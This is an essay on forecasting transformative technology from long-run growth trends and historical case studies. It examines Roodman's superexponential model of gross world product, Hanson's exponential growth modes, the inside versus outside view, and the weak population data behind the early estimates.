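# Weighing long-run trends against historical case studies when forecasting transformative technology

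## What growth curves and historical episodes can each tell a forecaster

A transformative technology is one that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasts of when the next one will arrive, and how it will affect economic growth, rest largely on two kinds of historical evidence, aggregate trends and case studies. An aggregate trend is a pattern over time in a summary measure such as gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. A historical case study examines one episode closely, such as the spread of electricity, and tries to establish causes. Good case studies draw on granular data, which cover individual regions, industries, firms or tasks rather than the total. Forecasts depend heavily on which piece of history the forecaster starts from. This difficulty is older than artificial intelligence (AI), which is the main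 current application.

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. World population growth, even on the United Nations' high projection, will slow from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Poorer countries that now grow faster will probably slow down once they catch up with the leaders, as Japan did. Together these trends imply that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives that as the reasonable conventional forecast, but also fits a single random growth process to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE. In that model, output goes to infinity, at a median date of 2047.

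Infinite output is impossible, and Roodman reads the result as a sign of instability, not as a literal prediction. But his curve diverges from a steady-growth forecast well before 2047. Gross world product (GWP) was about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Growth of 2.5% a year would bring it to about $115 trillion in 2037. The simple curve in Roodman's plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), puts GWP at $500 trillion that year.

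### Growth rates and doubling times

Under exponential growth, the percentage rate stays constant, so every doubling takes the same time. A doubling takes about 41 years at 1.7% a year and 28 years at 2.5%. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* uses 30% a year as the threshold for "explosive" growth of the world economy, a rate at which the economy doubles in less than three years. Gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year.

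Under superexponential growth the percentage rate itself rises. The usual equation makes the growth rate a power of the level:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *y* is output, *s* is a constant, and *B* is the scale exponent. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential at rate *s*, and if *B* is above zero, the growth rate rises with output. Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* for GWP is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46% and makes the next doubling about 32% shorter. The table compares two imaginary economies whose first doubling takes 20 years.

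| Output (start = 1) | Exponential, *B* = 0: year reached | Growth rate then | Superexponential, *B* = 0.55: year reached | Growth rate then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5% | 20 | 4.2% |
| 4 | 40 | 3.5% | 34 | 6.2% |
| 8 | 60 | 3.5% | 43 | 9.0% |
| 16 | 80 | 3.5% | 49 | 13% |
| 32 | 100 | 3.5% | 54 | 19% |
| 1,024 | 200 | 3.5% | 62 | 130% |
| infinite | never | | 63 | |

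The superexponential doubling times shrink by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many of them fit into 63 years. Mathematicians call this form of growth hyperbolic. Note how little separates the two economies at year 20: output is identical, and the growth rates differ by less than a percentage point. With noisy data nobody could tell them apart. The length of the record therefore matters a great deal, and Karnofsky makes the same point about real history. Growth looks steady over the last two hundred years and mostly accelerating over the whole record, so the steady stretch might be a blip. (It might also mean that something changed for good. The curve alone cannot settle that.)

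The exponential and superexponential equations also rest on different assumptions about whether the parts of an economy interact. If two populations each grow at 2% a year, their combined population grows at 2% whether or not they interact. Roodman credits this observation to von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who applied the superexponential equation to world population in 1960. For scale to raise the growth rate, the parts have to interact, for instance by copying each other's inventions. A single superexponential curve for the whole world since 10,000 BCE therefore treats humanity as one pool of ideas, which is a strong assumption for the millennia when the Americas and Eurasia had almost no contact.

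### The Industrial Revolution at three levels of detail

The Industrial Revolution can be almost invisible in long-run plots of gross world product (GWP). When Roodman plots GWP against the number of years before 2047, with both axes on logarithmic scales, twelve thousand years of output lie close to a straight line, and the Industrial Revolution is only a small deviation from it. The event also falls almost exactly on trend in a rough plot of GWP against its doubling time in AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020). However, logarithmic plots are hard to judge by eye. When Roodman fitted his model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model by then had the earlier surge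 in its data. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

Historians instead ask why growth took off in Britain when it did, and variously credit coal, wages, machinery and institutions. On this approach, the Industrial Revolution looks more like a phase change, a one-off shift from one growth regime to another. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) found this reading at least as consistent with the evidence as a long hyperbolic trend. One commenter on the essay leaned towards sudden jumps because the explanations for them were concrete, while the explanation for continuous growth was vague. Another replied that with too many explanations the account "starts to get continuous again", and that the agricultural revolution may look simple only because it happened so long ago. That reply seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who identifies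 revolutions by how well they can be explained.

Granular data can show patterns that are missing from both the total and the historical narrative. One suggestion in the same discussion is that apparent jumps come from a small group that grows faster than everyone else until it makes up much of the total. Suppose 1% of an economy grows at 5% a year and the other 99% at 1%. Total growth is 1.0% a year at the start, 2.3% after a century and 4.1% after 150 years. Someone with only the total would see growth speeding up as the economy got bigger and might fit a superexponential curve to it. But each part still grows at its original rate, so total growth can never exceed 5%. Britain's mechanised industries are an obvious candidate for the fast-growing part, but confirming this would require figures by region and industry.

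The forecast depends on how one reads the history of growth. AI Impacts points out that if the Industrial Revolution was a wild departure from trend, then particular new technologies can sometimes change the growth of the whole world economy. In that case, a forecaster should study the technologies. If history is instead a sequence of separate growth regimes, the present one may continue for some time at a steadier pace than the hyperbolic curve implies, and then give way to a much faster one.

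### Inside and outside views

Much of this argument takes its vocabulary from Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), which separates singular information, or evidence about the particular case, from distributional information, or knowledge of how similar cases turned out. When forecasting a new novel's sales, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of other novels are distributional information. Forecasting from the specifics of the case is now called the inside view, and forecasting from the statistics of past cases is called the outside view. The set of past cases is the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within it is the base rate.

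Their complaint was that people neglect the statistics even when they have them. A builder finishes on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but with ten independent ones at 10% each, the chance of at least one is 65%. Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, tells how he fell into the trap himself. His team, a year into writing a school textbook, guessed that it needed about two more years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, about comparable teams. About 40% had never finished, Fox said, and none of the others had taken less than seven years. The book took eight more. (Kahneman calls the accuracy of that base rate a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the method.)

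The outside view was meant to be combined with knowledge of the case. In Kahneman and Tversky's procedure, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. The editor correctly picks the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which gives a predictability score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast therefore moves 60% of the way from the average to the editor's guess, giving 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. The weight on the specifics depends on how well such specifics have predicted outcomes before. For transformative technologies, nobody has a track record from which to calculate that weight with any confidence.

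Trends and case studies can each support either an outside view or an inside view. Roodman calls his twelve-thousand-year curve an outside view and the conventional 2.5% forecast an inside view, though the conventional forecast is also mostly a trend, over a shorter period. Kahneman's team extrapolated from the two chapters it had written, and he counts that as the inside view. Tetlock and Mellers (2002), in *The Great Rationality Debate*, likewise list extrapolating trends among the habits of inside forecasters. Fox had known the histories of the other teams all along, and had still guessed about two years, like everyone else. His case knowledge became an outside view when he counted those teams' outcomes.

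The original test is whether the forecaster compares the case with a class of others whose outcomes are known. A single curve through the history of one planet fits that test awkwardly. Roodman estimates a distribution of growth changes from successive stretches of the record, which is reasonable, although these are parts of one history and hardly separate cases. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, he warned against taking the distinction too seriously, even as a spectrum, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* shows that the term's spread to ever more methods is disputed. Kahneman and Tversky themselves wrote that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant distributional data, and gave the demand for nuclear energy in 2000, then 23 years away, as an example of an essentially unique problem. Their findings on textbooks and building projects therefore support a long-run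 growth curve less than the shared label suggests.

### The trade-off

World totals are less noisy than regional figures because a bad harvest in one region and a boom in another partly cancel, at least where the errors are independent. If every estimate of ancient output rests on the same guess, adding more regions does not help. Totals also leave less room for storytelling. Garfinkel felt that ten thousand years of economic history are too "complex and heterogeneous" for a model with one variable and a few stable parameters. Roodman thought the feeling understandable but worth challenging, and psychology gives him some support. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past. Roodman also pointed out that any curve will fit even the Manhattan skyline if one says nothing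 about the size and pattern of its errors. Unlike most historical narratives, a model with explicit errors can fail a test against data, as his own did for 1820.

A long-run growth curve doesn't show what caused the growth. US income per person has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). That period covers electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, and a case study of any of them would describe a transformed economy. Perhaps none of them affected the long-run growth rate. Or perhaps the economy needed all of them just to keep growing at 2%, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests in discussing Jones's article. Both explanations fit the same curve, but they imply different growth rates if such inventions stopped.

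Totals also hide changes in growth regime. The first two points in Roodman's GWP series are 5,000 years apart, so growth could have surged and collapsed several times between them without the series showing it. The choice of curve can also determine the forecast in advance. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve, which levels off by construction, to internet adoption in the early 2000s. He expected use to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it is now around 92%. Modis had offered the number loosely, but it illustrates a general problem. The ceiling came from the early data and the shape of the curve, not from any knowledge of why people were going online.

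If a case study establishes that growth took off because of some condition, a forecaster can check whether that condition holds today. But there are only two generally recognised accelerations of the world economy, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and historians study them because they know how they ended. Regions that had the coal and the machines but never took off get less attention, so the apparent causes look more reliable than they were. Kahneman and Tversky warned that hindsight makes outcomes seem more predictable than they were, and that people draw too much confidence from small amounts of consistent evidence. In one of their experiments, people predicted students' class standing from first-year grades. They made essentially the same prediction from a single B as from an A and a C, but were much more confident about the single B. A single well-documented revolution can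 make a forecaster overconfident in the same way.

Kahneman and Tversky faced the same tension when choosing a reference class. The broadest class gives the best estimate of the distribution but may include cases too different to compare. The narrowest gives the closest comparison, but the next case may fall outside the range it covers. For a novel, they suggested using other books on the same topic as a compromise. World growth has no such obvious reference class. The nearest candidates, such as earlier accelerations in single regions or the histories of individual technologies, are smaller than the event forecasters want to predict.

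## How a long-run growth curve is turned into a forecast

There is only one world history, so a trend forecaster has to extrapolate from it without comparing it with others. This requires a time series of past output, an equation for growth, values for the equation's constants, and a starting point for the projection. The equation gets most of the attention, but the starting point also matters a good deal.

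### From the equation to a date

The superexponential equation sets the growth rate of output, *y*, at *s* × *y*^*B*. The growth rate is the yearly change in output divided by output, so the yearly change is *s* × *y*^(1+*B*).

A substitution makes this easy to solve. Let *x* = 1/*y*^*B*, a quantity that shrinks as output grows. A line of calculus shows that *x* falls by the same amount, *s* × *B*, every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a date one can work out in advance, and *x* is zero only when *y* is infinite. In terms of output, with *y*₀ for output at the start and *t* for the years since then:

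*y* = (*y*₀^(−*B*) − *s* × *B* × *t*)^(−1/*B*)

The bracket reaches zero after *y*₀^(−*B*) / (*s* × *B*) years, which simplifies to:

years until infinity = 1 / (*B* × current growth rate)

So every *B* above zero gives a finite date, though it can be far off. An economy now growing at 3% a year would reach that date in 61 years if *B* is 0.55 and in 333 years if *B* is 0.1.

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If *B* is 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before, so the next doublings take 13 years, 9 years, 6 years and so on. Including the first 19 years, the whole series adds up to 19 / (1 − 0.683), or about 60 years, so the curve reaches infinity around 2060. If *B* is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the curve reaches infinity around 2038.

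The year in which growth passes 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, is more useful to forecast than the date at which the curve reaches infinity. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asks whether growth will pass that threshold by 2100. The table shows both dates for several exponents, all calculated from the 2000–2019 doubling.

| *B* | Next doubling complete | Growth passes 30% a year | Infinity |
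|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2038 | never | never |
| 0.1 | 2037 | 2246 | 2284 |
| 0.25 | 2035 | 2104 | 2119 |
| 0.55 | 2032 | 2053 | 2060 |
| 1 | 2029 | 2034 | 2038 |

All five curves pass through the same two points, and their dates for the next doubling are within nine years of each other. But the answer to Davidson's question is yes when *B* is 0.55 and no when it is 0.25. Two recent data points cannot determine *B*, so its value has to come from the long record.

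### Adding shocks

Roodman estimates *B* with a version of the equation that allows for luck. Informally, it is:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B* + *δ* + random shock

The constant *δ* allows for depreciation, and a new shock arrives at every instant. A shock such as a plague or an invention changes output, and because growth depends on output, it also changes growth from then on. In the simple equation, the time left until output becomes infinite is proportional to 1/*y*^*B*, so a shock that raises output by 10% shortens that time by about 5%. That is 500 years when 10,000 years remain, but two years when 40 remain, so early shocks can move the date far more than late ones. In Roodman's plot of twenty simulated histories, all starting from the same output in 10,000 BCE, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others have not done so by 5000 CE.

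In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer fitted the equation to a million years of population estimates, using a standard regression with one independent error for each observation. But if two observations are a century apart, a shock in the first decade can affect growth for the next ninety years, which makes the errors larger and more lopsided than the regression assumes. Roodman tested the regression and his own method on simulated histories in which the true value of *B* was 0.552. The regression's estimates of *B* had a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.05 for his method.

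He estimates the constants by maximum likelihood. For any candidate values, the model gives a probability distribution for each entry in the output series, given the entry before it, and he picks the values that make the recorded sequence most probable. To get exact formulas, he ties the size of the shocks to *B*, and he concedes that this may misstate how random history was. His preferred data start in 10,000 BCE and have one observation per decade after 1950. From these data he estimates *B* at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, which implies a range of roughly 0.45 to 0.65. Across that range, the date at which the simple curve through 2000 and 2019 reaches infinity moves only from 2071 to 2052.

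The forecast depends on the choice of data more than the standard error suggests. Roodman ran four versions, with and without the period before 10,000 BCE and with annual or ten-yearly figures after 1950. *B* ranges from 0.43 to 0.63, and the median date of infinity from 2041 to 2073. The estimated chance that growth never takes off varies even more. It is 98% for the humans of 1 million BCE when the series starts then and uses annual recent data, but almost zero for the humans of 10,000 BCE in the preferred version. So his figure for the chance that the present economy never explodes, about 1 in 10^69, deserves very little weight. It assumes that the equation is right, which is most of what is in dispute.

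### Why the median date is 2047

In the preferred version of Roodman's model, output reaches infinity at a median date of 2047, 13 years earlier than in the simple curve, although the exponents are practically the same. The dates differ because the simple curve starts from the world's actual growth between 2000 and 2019, while Roodman's model calculates expected growth from the current level of output and constants fitted to twelve thousand years of data, without using last year's growth rate. The next table applies his fitted constants to his own output series, in 1990 dollars, and compares the resulting growth with what happened.

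| Period | Output at start ($ billion) | Fitted growth rate at start | Actual average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 78 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1500–1700 | 274 | 0.32% | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 397 | 0.40% | 0.52% |
| 1820–1870 | 741 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 1,128 | 0.71% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 5,318 | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| 1980–1990 | 20,026 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 2000–2010 | 36,806 | 4.9% | 3.8% |
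| 2010–2019 | 53,704 | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| from 2019 | 73,640 | 7.1% | |

At the output of 2019 the fitted growth rate is about 7% a year. Actual growth that year was 2.9%. Put 7.1% into the formula for the years until infinity and the answer is about 25, which gives 2044. The shocks add roughly three years to the median, because they hold the typical path below the average one. (An economy that loses 10% and then gains 10% ends up 1% smaller.)

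So the 2047 date depends on growth more than doubling immediately, as if the slow growth since 1980 were bad luck that was about to end. That might be true, but it would be better to start the forecast from the world's current growth rate, which gives a date of around 2060.

### How well the model fits

Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories that Roodman simulates from 10,000 BCE. This fit is less impressive than it looks because he chose the model's constants to match that same path. His formal tests are more demanding. If the model is right, each observation is equally likely to land at any percentile of the distribution predicted from the previous observation, and one observation's percentile doesn't help predict the next.

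The preferred version passes on the first count (p = 0.49, where p is the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the model is right), though Roodman warns that it may pass only because 35 observations are too few to expose a problem. It fails on independence (p = 0.007) because, as the table above shows, actual growth was mostly above the fitted rate from 1700 to 1980 and has been below it since. Independent shocks would rarely produce streaks that long.

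A stricter test predicts each date using only earlier data. When Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions. That is a two-sided p value of about 0.1, which is not enough to reject the model at the usual 5% level. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, which is stronger evidence against the model. If the model is right, the probability of three particular results in a row being that high is 1 in 1,000, and the probability of such a run somewhere among the 14 dates he tested is about 1 in 100. The last four results, from 1990 on, are all low.

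The equation therefore captures the overall acceleration but misses both the surge in growth during industrialization and the steady growth of recent times. This is a problem for forecasters, who are trying to predict when growth will next speed up or slow down.

### What the infinity means

Roodman traces part of the equation's problem to its use of calculus, which lets every innovation spread instantly and feed straight back into further innovation, whereas real innovation comes in steps. He illustrates this with a toy economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and at first produces one unit of output a year. Over each generation, some of the output goes back into all four inputs. Because better technology multiplies whatever the other inputs produce, output rises from 1 to 4 to 36 to 1,764. It stays finite in every generation but soon becomes absurdly large.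 *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) makes the same point about a related model, which diverges at a finite date in its continuous version but not in its step-by-step version.

This removes the infinity, but the forecast still includes explosive growth. Growth of 30% a year is far below the point where the continuous approximation breaks down, so the impossibility of infinity is not enough reason to dismiss the forecast.

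Limited natural resources might stop growth from following its long-run curve. When Roodman adds a stock of resources that economic activity depletes, his simulated economy accelerates much as it did without them, then exhausts the stock and collapses to nothing. He hopes this scenario is unrealistic, partly because the model holds fixed how people invest and how much damage they do, while real people would respond as conditions changed.

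Roodman accepts that the best model of the past may not be the best model of the future. He concludes that another economic explosion will probably come if the long-run pattern continues, most plausibly through AI, and that steady growth is less secure than it looks after two calm centuries. The claim that growth is unstable is easier to defend than any specific date for an explosion, but it is also much vaguer, because "unstable" covers both boom and collapse and almost any dramatic century would support it.

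### Growth as a sequence of modes

The economist Hanson (1998) proposes the main rival curve in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He treats history as a few long stretches of ordinary exponential growth, which he calls modes, each far faster than the one before. He uses a series of 54 estimates of world output, from 2 million BCE to 2000.

In the simplest version, total output is a sum of exponentials. A fast-growing part of the economy starts out too small to notice and eventually outgrows everything else. Hanson needed four terms for a good fit, and one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious period of history. It seemed to be there only to smooth the transition to industry. His preferred version has three modes and an adjustable blend between neighbours:

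combined output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

Here *x* and *y* are the old and new modes. If *a* is 1, the formula is a plain sum. The new mode takes over abruptly when *a* is large and very gradually when *a* is near zero. The fitted values of *a* are 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other grow.

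| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four | Largest term from | Doubling time, blend of three | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| (no clear name) | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The world economy has never doubled in as little as 6.3 years. That figure follows from the very gradual blend, in which industry draws level with farming only in 2020 and overall growth has not yet reached the industrial rate. At that crossover the growth rate is halfway between those of the two modes, or about 5.5% a year. Actual growth in 2019 was about half that, so Hanson's preferred curve overshot the real economy, as Roodman's did.

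To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that it will differ from industry about as much as earlier modes differed from their predecessors. In the blended version, doubling times shrank by a factor of roughly 150 to 250 at each of three steps. One of those steps is questionable because it runs from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the hunting economy. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this estimate remarkably precise, but it is precise because the three ratios happen to be similar. The sum of four exponentials fits nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7% for the blended version, and the same procedure then gives a doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years.

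The timing is even less certain. If industry multiplied output as much as hunting or farming did before giving way, the blended version puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120. In his December 2000 abstract, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he later forecast that within a century or so the economy would shift, in less than five years, to doubling every month or faster.

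Hanson also tested his curves by using only data up to 1900 to predict growth by 2000. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold. The blended version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold because it put the crossover to industry around 2060. But industry was well under way by 1900, so the test shows that the method can extend a growth mode that has already begun, not that it can anticipate a new one, as the forecast of two-week doublings requires.

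The two approaches differ less in the very long run than they seem to. The growth rate rose almost in proportion to output across Hanson's last two transitions, which corresponds to a scale exponent of about 0.9. Roodman points out that if such transitions continued, each growth mode would end so quickly that output would also reach infinity at a finite date.

A hyperbolic curve and Hanson's sequence of growth modes imply different amounts of warning. On a hyperbolic curve, growth speeds up for decades beforehand, so a long spell of steady growth is evidence against an approaching explosion. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Because growth in this model stays steady until shortly before a new mode takes over,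 steady growth today is almost no evidence about when the next one will come.

### What a good fit is worth

Many curves fit much the same historical record, but they disagree about when, or whether, growth reaches infinity. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola reaches it in 2004. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, give a date of 2052, plus or minus ten years, for both population and output. Roodman's model gives a median of 2047 for output, but 2175 when he applies it to population. He also describes a model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which the logarithm of output can grow exponentially, so that growth accelerates forever without reaching infinity on any date. Accelerating growth in the past therefore doesn't establish that a finite date exists.

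Graphs make the choice look easier than it is. Twelve thousand years of output form a straight line only when the horizontal axis shows the time left until a chosen end date, and the end date is what is in question. Hanson used 2050 for one of his graphs and called that date somewhat arbitrary. He also plotted growth rates against the level of output, which requires no end date, and those points scatter much more.

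Summary measures can overstate how well a curve fits just as badly. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, report that an extremely simple model accounts for more than 99% of the variation in world economic and population growth over almost two thousand years. Roodman's series has 23 output figures from the year 1 to 1970, using one per decade from 1940. A curve that matches the five twentieth-century figures exactly but puts world output at zero for all the centuries before would also account for just over 99% of the variation, measured in dollars, because nearly all the variation lies in the last few points. Korotayev and Malkov's model may well be much better than this, but the percentage alone can't show it.

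The claim that a curve fits means little until its author says how large the errors should be and whether one error should help predict the next. The data then have a definite probability under each model, so the models can be compared. Whether the errors are independent matters especially for output, because a shock in the year 500 still affects the level of output in 600. A series of 54 levels therefore contains much less than 54 separate pieces of evidence.

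By this standard, Hanson's and Roodman's results do not settle the argument between them. Hanson reports an average error of 10% for the hyperbola, far worse than for his modes. But he fitted a hyperbola with no shocks, which has to pass near every point since 2 million BCE, while in Roodman's model each shock moves the economy onto a new path. Roodman decisively rejects exponential growth (p below 0.001), but the version he tested has a single constant rate from 10,000 BCE to today, which Hanson never proposed. Neither author ran a fair comparison, which would give Hanson's modes a proper error term, fit both models to the same series, and make some allowance for Hanson's eight adjustable constants against Roodman's four.

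## How reliable the long-run numbers are

Hanson and Roodman disagree about the shape of long-run growth, but they fitted their curves to largely the same numbers. For 10,000 BCE to 1400, both rely on population estimates from one popular reference book, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Even a fair statistical comparison of the two curves would depend on those estimates.

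### Where the figures come from

World output is population multiplied by income per head, and hardly anyone measured either before the nineteenth century. The table shows how Roodman assembled his preferred series.

| Date | Population | Income per head |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | McEvedy and Jones | $400, an assumed subsistence level |
| 5000–200 BCE | McEvedy and Jones | interpolated from population |
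| 1 and 1000 CE | McEvedy and Jones | Maddison |
| other dates, 200–1400 | McEvedy and Jones | interpolated from population |
| 1500–2010 | Maddison | Maddison |
| 2011–2019 | United Nations | International Monetary Fund growth rates |

Before 1500, Roodman's output series is mostly a population series expressed in dollars. From 10,000 BCE to the year 1, population rises 42-fold and income per head by only 17%. Of the 21 income figures before 1500, Roodman assumes one, takes two from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and estimates the other 18 by supposing that income rose and fell with population. That rule probably gets the Black Death's effect on income backwards. Income per head in his series falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the plague left the average European better off.

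Maddison's population figures are not a separate source either. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, reports that Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500. Maddison changed 23% of their country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500.

De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, estimated early incomes another way. From the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, income per head was about $1,165 higher for each extra percentage point of world population growth. De Long assumed that this relationship also held earlier and calculated income from population growth, again using population figures mostly from McEvedy and Jones. His estimates show income per head rising by about a fifth between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison later estimated a slight fall. Hanson fitted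 his growth modes to De Long's series, changing only the population figures before 10,000 BCE.

Later work mostly reuses these numbers. The growth economist Charles Jones (not the atlas's co-author) took the population figures in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999) from Kremer, as De Long had. HYDE, a database often used in climate research, offers evenly spaced estimates for the whole world, but Roodman found no sign that it added new information about early populations. He warns that such interpolation can do harm when population is the subject of study. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a review of sources for the book *What We Owe the Future*, found only De Long's series and Maddison's project close to best practice for long-run world growth.

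Because of this copying, agreement between sources is weak evidence of accuracy. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, calls the data since the year 1 exceptionally good, largely because estimates from 400 to 1850 lie within 10% of their average. De Long had noticed the same agreement and warned that it showed only that the estimates were the same, not that they were correct.

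### How McEvedy and Jones made their estimates

McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers, and he and Jones admitted that they occasionally pulled figures out of the sky. Guinnane gives examples. Their estimates for Burma go back to 400 BCE, but they had only a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871. They gave Afghanistan half of Iran's population at every date before 1900. Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800. Of the 82 countries with figures for both the year 1 and the year 1000, 35% have populations that exactly double. Adding up the countries therefore does little to cancel the errors, because many of the figures are copies of one another.

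McEvedy and Jones also used the expected shape of population growth to choose between estimates. Their figure for the year 1 is about 100 million below the one for 1000. They defended it against a rival estimate on the grounds that it fitted better on the "exponentially rising curve" that, in their view, everyone accepted. Constant growth between their figures for 10,000 BCE and 1000 CE would give 181 million people in the year 1, and they chose 170 million. (That may be partly coincidence, since their figures for the centuries in between don't follow a constant rate.)

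Fitting a curve to interpolated numbers is circular. Suppose someone guesses the population at two dates, draws a smooth curve between them and reads off ten values. Anyone who later fits the same kind of curve to all twelve numbers will find tiny errors and a very precise exponent, but the ten extra values add no information about the past. Interpolation can also bias the result against superexponential growth, because if the original author assumed a constant growth rate, the numbers would not show any real acceleration between the two dates.

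Estimates of population and economic performance can also be circular. McEvedy and Jones often estimated a region's population from how many people they judged its economy could feed, and economists have since used those estimates to measure how the economy was doing. Guinnane told the Long Now Foundation that this only returns the assumption McEvedy and Jones started with. Maddison preferred their figures for Africa because they had "assumed a more dynamic growth process", without independent evidence that African growth had been dynamic.

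The figures for years before 10,000 BCE are less reliable. Most come from the ecologist Edward Deevey, who in 1960 assumed that the area humans occupied had grown steadily for a million years and that population density within it had grown too. Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, points out that these two assumptions guarantee accelerating growth. Hanson replaced Deevey's figures with newer ones, including half a million people for the period between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. Roodman checked the source of that number and found that multiplying the land area and density given there yields 9.65 million. His preferred estimate of *B* excludes data from before 10,000 BCE, which seems wise.

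### The population of the year 1

The best evidence that growth was speeding up long before industrialization is a comparison in Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). World population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. In 2020, Garfinkel challenged the data for the first of these periods. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman uses the same figures, so if Garfinkel is right, seven of the 36 observations in Roodman's preferred series, covering about four-fifths of its twelve thousand years, come from that paragraph.

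Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that growth must still have been slower in the early period, however poor the data. Suppose there was fivefold growth between the year 0 and 1700, which is about what Roodman's output series shows. If growth had been equally fast for the previous 10,000 years, the total over that period would have been:

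5^(10,000 / 1,700) ≈ 13,000-fold

Roodman's series shows 49-fold growth. If all the growth had come from population, a 13,000-fold rise to 170 million people would mean that only about 13,000 people were alive in 10,000 BCE. The estimates are poor, but nobody thinks they are off by that much.

Christiano then showed how easily this argument fails. If the figure for the year 0 is too low, and there was really only twofold growth by 1500, the same calculation gives:

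2^(10,000 / 1,500) ≈ 100-fold

That is quite believable, so growth might not have accelerated at all before 1500. The result is so sensitive because the early period is about six times as long as the later one, which raises any error in later growth to roughly the sixth power. For example, overstating growth between the year 0 and 1700 by a factor of 1.5 overstates the implied earlier growth about 11-fold. Christiano provisionally accepted that the data could not settle the matter.

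The same weakness affects Kremer's comparison. The next table uses his populations for 10,000 BCE (4 million) and 1600 (545 million) and changes only the population for the year 1.

| Population in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 | Growth per year, 1 to 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 43 million | 0.024% | 0.159% |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.073% |
| 277 million | 0.042% | 0.042% |
| 298 million | 0.043% | 0.038% |

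The top and bottom rows put the population in the year 1 at 75% below and above Kremer's figure, which is the margin of error HYDE gives for that date. The growth rate rises more than sixfold in the top row and falls slightly in the bottom one. If the population was 277 million, the growth rate is constant for 11,600 years. According to Nielsen, published estimates for the year 1 spread about 30% either side of their average, so the highest is nearly twice the lowest. It is therefore quite possible that the error is large enough to remove the acceleration.

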